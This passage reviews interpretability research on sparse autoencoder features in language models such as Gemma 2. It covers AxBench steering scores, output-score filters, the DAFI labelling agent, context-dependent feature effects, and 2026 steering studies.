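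This test is partly circular, because it counts the same 20 tokens that determine the output score. AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is more independent. In AxBench, the model is steered towards a named concept, and a judge model gives its response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, reading fluently and following the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores zero overall.

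The table shows results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights, while LoReFT and ReFT-r1 learn how to edit the internal vector. The difference in means is the average activity on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't. All four need examples of the concept.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
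| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is the difference between the scores AxBench reported and those of their filtered features. Their rerun without a filter also scored higher than AxBench reported, perhaps because it used different instructions or because the judge's ratings are unstable. Compared with that rerun, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

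The filtered SAE features came close to LoRA, but filtering also removes every concept whose feature has a low output score, while the other methods were scored on all concepts. The result still shows that many accurately labeled features steer poorly, and that a quick test on a single unrelated prompt can identify many of them.

### Features in the middle of a computation

A feature with a low output score may still drive some answers. The neutral prompt contains no problem to solve, and the score counts only tokens that the feature's own decoder direction favours. Suppose a feature represents that the question asks for a capital. On the prompt about Kobe Bryant, it might combine with the California feature to promote "Sacramento". After "In my experience," there is no state feature for it to combine with, and "Sacramento" might not be among its 20 tokens.

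This matters most in the middle layers, where both scores tend to be low. The California, Lakers and Kobe Bryant features came from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and they drove the answer mainly by contributing to later steps. A researcher who kept only features with high output scores could discard intermediate steps like these.

Features that act through attention are also easy to miss. Liu and Deng used the next layer's weights to find features that should change where a token attends, and others that should attract attention from later tokens. Removing a feature that should change where a token attends typically changed attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing another feature of matched size at the same position, depending on the model, layer and attention head. For features that should attract attention, the change was 9 to 37 times as large.

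A feature's role in attention can therefore be fairly lasting and predictable from the weights. Whether the feature affects a particular answer depends on what the other tokens contain. For example, if a feature makes the last token attend to a city's name, the effect on the answer depends on which city it is. The experiment also measured attention rather than answers, so some of these features may have changed where the model attended without changing what it predicted.

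### Describing both ends of a feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two methods to describe a feature's usual effect in words. One gives a language model the tokens that the feature's decoder direction most favours and most suppresses. The other amplifies the feature on 32 short random texts and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average. Both take far less computation than searching a large collection of texts for ones that activate the feature.

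Labels from these methods predicted the effects of steering better than labels made from activating texts, but were worse at predicting when a feature fires. In the second test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. Labels made from both kinds of information did best on both tests. Even the best of these combined labels leave much of a feature's effect unexplained. For residual-stream features, a judge using them could pick out the text produced by steering about two thirds of the time, compared with one third by guessing.

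The same study shows that a feature can seem inactive because of the texts researchers use. In some SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, up to 29% of features never fired on the reference collection. The team wrote new prompts based on the tokens those features seemed to promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the sampled residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP ones. Many of the successful prompts contained just one token after the start-of-sequence marker, so some of these features may still be irrelevant to ordinary text.

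*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFI, an agent that describes a feature's input and output and explains how the two are related. DAFI finds text on which the feature fires, amplifies the feature there and records which tokens become more likely. It then proposes both descriptions and the explanation, tests all three and revises those that fail.

They applied the agent to 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, and both descriptions passed the tests for 215 of them. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29.3% of those 215. For another 63.7%, the concepts were different but related. One such feature fires on words about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. Another fires on "alone" and promotes words such as "horrible" and "cruel". For the remaining 7%, no connection was established. One of these features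 fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

The input and output concepts differed for 70.7% of the features. Most of the differences were shifts between related ideas, so an input label can still be useful when the two concepts differ. Deciding whether they differ is also a matter of judgement, because one could reasonably describe both tourism and Malibu as "travel". A language model helped classify the pairs, and the authors reviewed the results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' earlier comparison by hand also found that the two concepts matched for only a minority of features.

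Output descriptions are most useful when a feature promotes the same kind of token each time. Averaging output changes over random texts can hide an effect that varies between texts. DAFI partly avoids this by testing features in contexts where they fire, but its output description must still summarise those contexts in one concept.

### One feature in many contexts

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* directly tests whether removing a feature has the same effect in different contexts, using three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It represents each removal's effect on the logits of the whole vocabulary as a vector, rescales the vectors to the same length, and compares their directions. If removing a feature always raises and lowers the same tokens in the same proportions, all of that feature's vectors point the same way.

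The study compared two groups of features. "Value-like" features are associated with stable information, such as which country a city is in. The study selected these for their role in changing the model's answer about a city's country. Pointer-like features are associated with an operation, such as copying an earlier word. The study selected these by looking for features that were active on at least 90% of correctly answered examples of a task and consistently active across different versions of it. The tasks were copying a word from an earlier sequence, matching groups of words to labels, applying invented rules and translating words.

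A single consistent direction was rare in both groups. Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data had one. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects that mostly varied within a few directions. Of the 239 combinations of pointer-like feature, task and SAE, only three had a single consistent direction, and three more had effects within a few directions. In 74 combinations, the effects were spread over many directions or followed no clear pattern. The analysis did not support any description of the other 159.

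But the pointer-like features mattered as a group. They include the nine that, when removed together, made the model fail most of the word-matching examples. With another SAE, removing 20 features reduced accuracy on the invented rules from 100% to 17.9%, while removing similarly active features instead reduced it only to 92.1%.

The two results are compatible, because a copying feature can drive many answers but has to promote different tokens in different contexts. Suppose it raises the logit of "apple" by 2 when the answer is "apple", and the logit of "car" by 2 when the answer is "car". Its effect on the vocabulary's logits points in a different direction each time, although it always supports the correct answer. If M is the correct answer's logit minus that of a baseline token chosen for each prompt, the feature's effect on M is 2 for both prompts. If M is always the logit of "apple"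 minus the logit of "pear", the effect is 2 for the first prompt and 0 for the second.

Some features were active in several tasks. In one SAE, four of the five copying features were also among the nine for word matching. These four might support a general ability to use information from earlier in the prompt. But the study measured accuracy only after removing features in groups, so it did not show that any single feature supported the right answer in each task.

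The rarity of consistent directions also needs careful interpretation. Rescaling gives a tiny change as much weight as a large one, so a feature that matters on a few prompts and does almost nothing on the rest can look inconsistent. The test also requires agreement over the whole vocabulary, which is more than a researcher needs to know whether a feature favours Sacramento over Albany. Finally, the results come from one layer of one small model.

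Nourbakhsh and colleagues found instability in a narrower measure, the model's preference for the correct option in a multiple-choice question over the strongest wrong one. They varied the option labels ("A.", "(A)" or "A:") and the order of the options, neither of which changes the question's meaning. The features they had selected were not detectably more likely than random features to shift this preference in the same direction across these versions.

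Steering a feature by four times its usual variation had an average effect of 0.268, compared with 0.164 when steering by its usual variation. But the effect grew steadily with strength in only 52% of the combinations of feature and prompt. A measurement at one strength can therefore be misleading about the effect at another, even for the same feature and prompt.

The study also tested features chosen by an adapted version of an earlier method for detecting false answers. In the test at the last token of the prompt, these features typically fired on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.1% for the team's own selection. Changing one shifted the preference by 1.76 on average, compared with 0.154 for the team's selection. But over 95% of the features this method relied on were strongly associated with things such as the option letter, the prompt format or the length of the text, and changing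 them did not correct wrong answers detectably more often. A frequently active feature can therefore have a large effect on many answers without representing anything specific to their content.

### Steering results from 2026

Later studies disagree about how useful the output score is. Liu and colleagues compared it with a filter based on descriptions from DAFI, using AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The DAFI filter did 30.5% better than the output-score filter, averaged over different numbers of retained features, and 23.2% better than no filter, which implies that the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter. The score may therefore work less well in the smaller model or with this steering procedure.

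Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose features mainly by their activations and got good steering results. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and looked for features that fired often on posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and rarely on others. They also required a minimum output score and kept the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features did about as well as the published LoRA result, although prompting was still better.

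Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. Features that reliably fire on a topic can therefore often promote it too, even though input and output features are generally separate. Careful labels probably help, because a label that fits a feature on thousands of posts is less likely to describe a pattern that 20 examples happened to share. The comparison with LoRA is again uneven, since Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts that their features represented well, while the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts. They also chose the best steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all.

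Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered with many features at once. They ranked features by how much a measure such as average activation differed between good and bad examples of a task. Steering success rose as they added features, then levelled off or fell. In Gemma 2 2B, they built 32 sets of 100 features, each combining the top 50 with 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of these sets did better than the top 100. One would expect a few of the 32 to do so by chance, but the result does suggest that a feature's exact rank is a poor guide to its effect.

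They then added features whose decoder directions were similar to those of the top-ranked ones. This helped in every comparison they report, but usually by less than two percentage points. The largest gain was in Llama 2 7B, where success at avoiding toxic text rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. In that model, SAE features also outperformed adding the average difference between good and bad examples, which succeeded 67.9% of the time. In Gemma 2 2B, the advantage over this simpler method was small, and on one task the simpler method did slightly better. The study is stronger evidence for steering with groups of SAE features than for any claim about a single feature.

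*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that amplifying features associated with helpful responses gave a win rate of 62.5%, while suppressing them gave 35.0%. Features associated with harmful responses showed the reverse pattern, with 35.7% when amplified and 62.9% when suppressed. No other method in the comparison had the expected effect in all four conditions. Features can therefore influence a broad quality of the response fairly dependably, even if their effects on particular words vary.

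None of these results shows which features drive ordinary answers. A feature can work well for steering but have no effect on a given answer because it is inactive on that prompt. Steering also often uses activations far outside the normal range, and Guo and colleagues found that gradients from an ordinary run poorly predict the effect there. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

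### What can be said of a feature in general

Researchers can describe some things about a feature without referring to a particular question: which texts usually activate it, how often it fires, which tokens its decoder direction favours, and what the model tends to write when they amplify it. They may also be able to predict from the weights that it will influence attention. The first two findings depend on the collection of texts, and the effect of amplification depends on the prompts and how strongly they amplify the feature.

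A claim that a feature drives an answer is specific to a prompt, an output measure and a reference value. To generalise it, researchers have to repeat the test on a defined set of prompts. For example, they might find that removing the California feature lowers the preference for the correct capital by at least 0.5 on 18 of 20 questions about Californian athletes. That would be good evidence that the feature usually drives the answer to this kind of question, but little evidence about questions on California's climate or on athletes from Texas.

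Effects of opposite sign cancel in an average, so it is better to report separately how often the feature supports the answer, opposes it and has little effect. The prompts should include rewordings and, for multiple-choice questions, different orders of the options.

Claims that a feature merely responds to the prompt are harder to generalise. A feature for the word "alone" may have little effect on the model's answer about how John feels once later features represent his mood, but it could determine the answer when the question is which word John used. A feature that has no effect on a hundred similar prompts may still affect the answer to a different kind of question.
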